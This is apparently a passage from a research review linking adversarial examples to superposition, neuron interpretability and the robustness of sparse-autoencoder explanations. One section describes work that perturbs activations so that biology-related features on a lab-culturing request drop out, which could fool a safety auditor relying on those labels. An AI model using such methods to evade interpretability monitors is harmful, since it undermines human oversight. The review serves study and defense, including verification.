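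This sum works like the sum over weak inputs in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task. In that task, each weak input carried some information about the label, whereas under superposition the hundred features may be unrelated to dogs. That would explain why their combined traces in the image look like noise.

### What adversarial training does to superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested this account on toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units and reproduce them. Such a network stores more features when each one is rarer, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying the chance that each feature was present from 100% to 10%. They measured superposition as the number of features stored per dimension, and attacked each network with perturbations a tenth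 as long as the average input.

Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. When Gorton and Lewis built the attacks directly from the known weights, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Unexpectedly, vulnerability dropped temporarily where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. This is probably because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so there are few side effects to add up.

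Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension in the toy networks. In the pair that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the normally trained network. Adversarial training has to keep interference between features low in the worst case, not just on average as normal training does. If real networks behave the same way, this would help explain why robust networks lose accuracy, since they can represent fewer features. The robust toy networks also resisted attacks better than would be expected from their amount of superposition, so their features may also have been arranged in a way that made attacks harder.

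Nobody can count the features in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features in a long learned list. They trained the autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks with $\ell_2$ training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of features active at a time, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

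Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause, but it could also happen if robust networks activate fewer features per image. Suppose an image activates 16 equally strong features in a standard network and 8 in a robust one, all at right angles to one another. An autoencoder limited to 8 features at a time will miss half of them in the standard network and none in the robust one, although neither network has superposition.

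They also counted how many of the autoencoders' features each kind of image activated, on average, in the four main stages of a ResNet-18:

| Stage | Unaltered | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD almost tripled the count in the last stage. This is consistent with an attack that works through many features at once, but we can't tell from the count whether the cause is interference or weak evidence for the wrong class that the network learned from its training data. Running the same count on images with random noise would show how much of the increase comes from the images being unfamiliar.

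### Predicting the perturbation from the feature directions

Stevinson and colleagues went further and predicted the perturbation itself. In their toy task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. They can therefore recompute the correct label after an attack and count only the cases in which the network is wrong. The network squeezes the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. If $W_e$ is the matrix that does this and $w_j$ is the direction for class $j$, the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is $(w_k-w_j)^\top W_e\,x$. The best $\ell_2$ perturbation is therefore

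$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

For the cat, dog and truck this gives −1, 1 and 1.41, the same proportions as before.

PGD found almost exactly these perturbations. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is weaker support than it seems, because the network is linear. The formula is therefore the gradient of the lead, and PGD, which follows gradients, was very likely to find the same direction. A random search that uses only the network's scores reached a cosine similarity of 0.55 in the largest network.

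Changing the amount of superposition was a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The number of classes alone can't explain the vulnerability, because the network classified 11.1% of attacked inputs correctly with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions.

The toy task also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network also fooled another. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to predictive patterns in the data that different networks all learn. The two explanations are compatible, since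 the data determine how the features interfere in the toy task.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the class directions to predict how an attack, such as one from "truck" to "car", would change the scores of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, then compared the predictions with the measured changes. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

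Part of this effect follows from the design. If ten scores all depend on the same two numbers, an attack can't move one score without moving the others in a fixed pattern. But the effect also appeared without a narrow layer. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Another of their results counts against superposition in the last layer as the main cause of vulnerability. Widening the narrow layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the wider network lost a larger share of its accuracy to the attack. Stevinson and colleagues present these accuracies as evidence that vulnerability doesn't come from reduced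 capacity, which seems right, but removing most of the measured interference hardly helped either. Interference in earlier layers may matter more. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

### The case against superposition

The main evidence for superposition in vision came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misinterpreted this evidence. Cammarata had helped find it, in a circuit where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought the network stored the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but he now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

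In his account, flaws in InceptionV1's design made its last layers hard to interpret. When he trained it with later design improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. Superposition would instead predict more unrelated features in each neuron as networks get smaller.

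Cammarata extends the argument to language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of them had one main function, while 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of functions arose because a neuron's original function gradually broadened. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". These percentages depend on what counts as one function, as he acknowledges, and the person deciding that already has a hypothesis.

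Other evidence supports this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Their co-author Owen Lewis had earlier co-written the paper that attributes adversarial examples to superposition.

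The evidence is mixed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found curve detectors that researchers had missed when they looked at single neurons, and split some mixed neurons into clearer parts. But a curve at an in-between angle could activate two neighbouring curve neurons, so a meaningful combination need not involve unrelated features. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to interpret, explaining one prediction of a large model may mean interpreting a very large number of them.

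### Adversarial examples without superposition

If Cammarata is right, the toy experiments still show that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but real networks may not be in superposition. The same attack would still work. A "dog" neuron that receives a weight of 0.1 from each of 100 other neurons gains 0.5 when an attacker raises them all by 0.05, even if each of them has a single clear meaning. But these contributions would be weak evidence that the network had learned to use, such as grass or a collar, rather than side effects of having more features than neurons. Adversarial examples would then come mainly from the data, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, and a list of the neurons that a perturbation changed would be a fairly direct explanation of why it worked.

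Attacking the improved InceptionV1 and the original with the same budgets would be a good test. If the improved network is just as easy to fool, mixed neurons were not the main reason the original was vulnerable.

Readable neurons wouldn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from neurons responding to several features. For example, two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) each use both of a layer's neurons, so both neurons look mixed, but the features are at right angles and don't interfere. Features can also interfere in a part of the network that has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, but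 not in its MLP neurons. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 activations, as Stevinson and colleagues note, so its class directions cannot all be at right angles. An attacker could exploit overlap between class directions or between features.

### Explanations from a replacement network

Researchers who think neurons are too entangled to interpret usually explain a simpler network that imitates part of the original. This network can be a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which takes the same input as a block of neurons and imitates the block's output. Both represent their input with a few active features, and another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. The labels explain the original network only if the simpler one behaves the same way.

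Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether mechanistic interpretability remains reliable under attack in language models. Their main example is the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" had biological labels, such as mold growth and cellular processes. A safety auditor who relied on these labels might block the request. Ladner and Althoff made small changes of wording, such as "somebody" for "someone", and recorded how the activations at "culture" changed. They then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search the activations between those of the different wordings for one that suppressed the biological features. All four dropped out of the top eight, and only three of the original eight features remained.

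Changing "someone" to "somebody" did not do this by itself. The search found a point between the recorded activations, and there may be no sentence that produces it. The example also doesn't show that the replacement was wrong, because the model's features should have changed if the model itself no longer represented "culture" as biological at that point.

The same caution applies to their wider comparison of five model families. For each sentence, they took the range of every activation across all the paraphrases and let PGD choose any combination of values within those ranges. If two paraphrases give activations of (0, 0) and (1, 1), these ranges also allow (1, 0), which is far from both paraphrases' activations. The table shows the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after the attack, in the worst layer. Overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the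 number in either list.

| Model and replacement | One synonym | All synonyms | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

An overlap of 0.05 means the lists share about two of their 20 features. But GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases, so some of the instability comes from the model.

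### Proving how far the replacement can differ

Stable features aren't enough for faithfulness either. A replacement that always activated the same features would have a perfect overlap and explain nothing. Ladner and Althoff therefore compare outputs. A transcoder $T$ is $\delta$-equivalent to the block of neurons $M$ that it imitates if

$$\|M(h)-T(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{for every } h \text{ in the box.}$$

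For an autoencoder, $M(h)$ is simply $h$, because its task is to return its input.

The verifier sends the whole box through the original and the replacement together and computes an upper bound on their difference. Bounding the two outputs separately would give a looser bound because it ignores how they are related, a problem that also affected EVA, the attribution method of Fel and colleagues. The verifier tries smaller and larger values of $\delta$ to find approximately the smallest it can prove. PGD gives a lower bound by searching for the largest difference, so the true worst case lies between the two. For the Llama autoencoder's first layer, with one synonym changed, the median lower bound was 0.055 and the median upper bound was 0.225.

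In GPT-2, the gap was below 1 for the autoencoder at layer 1 and grew in later layers. The differences that PGD found also grew, so loose bounds can't fully explain the growth. Transcoders generally did worse than autoencoders, as expected, because reproducing a computation is harder than reconstructing an input. These gaps include any error the replacement already makes on the original sentence, and subtracting that error would show how much the attack adds.

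Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6, either on inputs found by PGD or with a penalty on the size of the set of possible differences. The penalty reduced the proven limit by about 90% on the boxes built from paraphrases. It also reduced the average number of active features on unaltered sentences from 74 to 14. The results were more mixed when every activation could vary by the same fixed amount. The table gives the median proven limit on the gap:

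| Allowed change | Original autoencoder | Trained with PGD | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 174.0 | 94.6 |

Training nearly tripled the limit for the smallest changes. The retrained autoencoder is safer to rely on for unusual inputs but probably worse for ordinary text, where its shorter list of features doesn't make it more faithful. Even after training, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. Each proof also covers only one layer. A guarantee for the whole model would need each layer's proof to cover everything the previous layer can produce, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the boxes are about five times too small for that.

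Attacking a sparse autoencoder is different from attacking the network it is used to study, much as altering a saliency map is different from changing the network's answer. An autoencoder used to study ordinary adversarial examples, as in Gorton and Lewis's work, only needs to stay accurate on perturbations that fool the original network. Stevinson and colleagues checked this on the image part of CLIP, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 0.02. They replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. If the autoencoder had missed what made the attack work, the network would have recovered the correct label. At layers 2, 5 and 8, it did so for only 1–2% of the attacked images, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 99%. At layer 11, it recovered the correct label for 11%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 86%. In the earlier layers,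 at least, the autoencoder's features preserve nearly everything that makes the attack succeed, although this doesn't test whether the features have been interpreted correctly.
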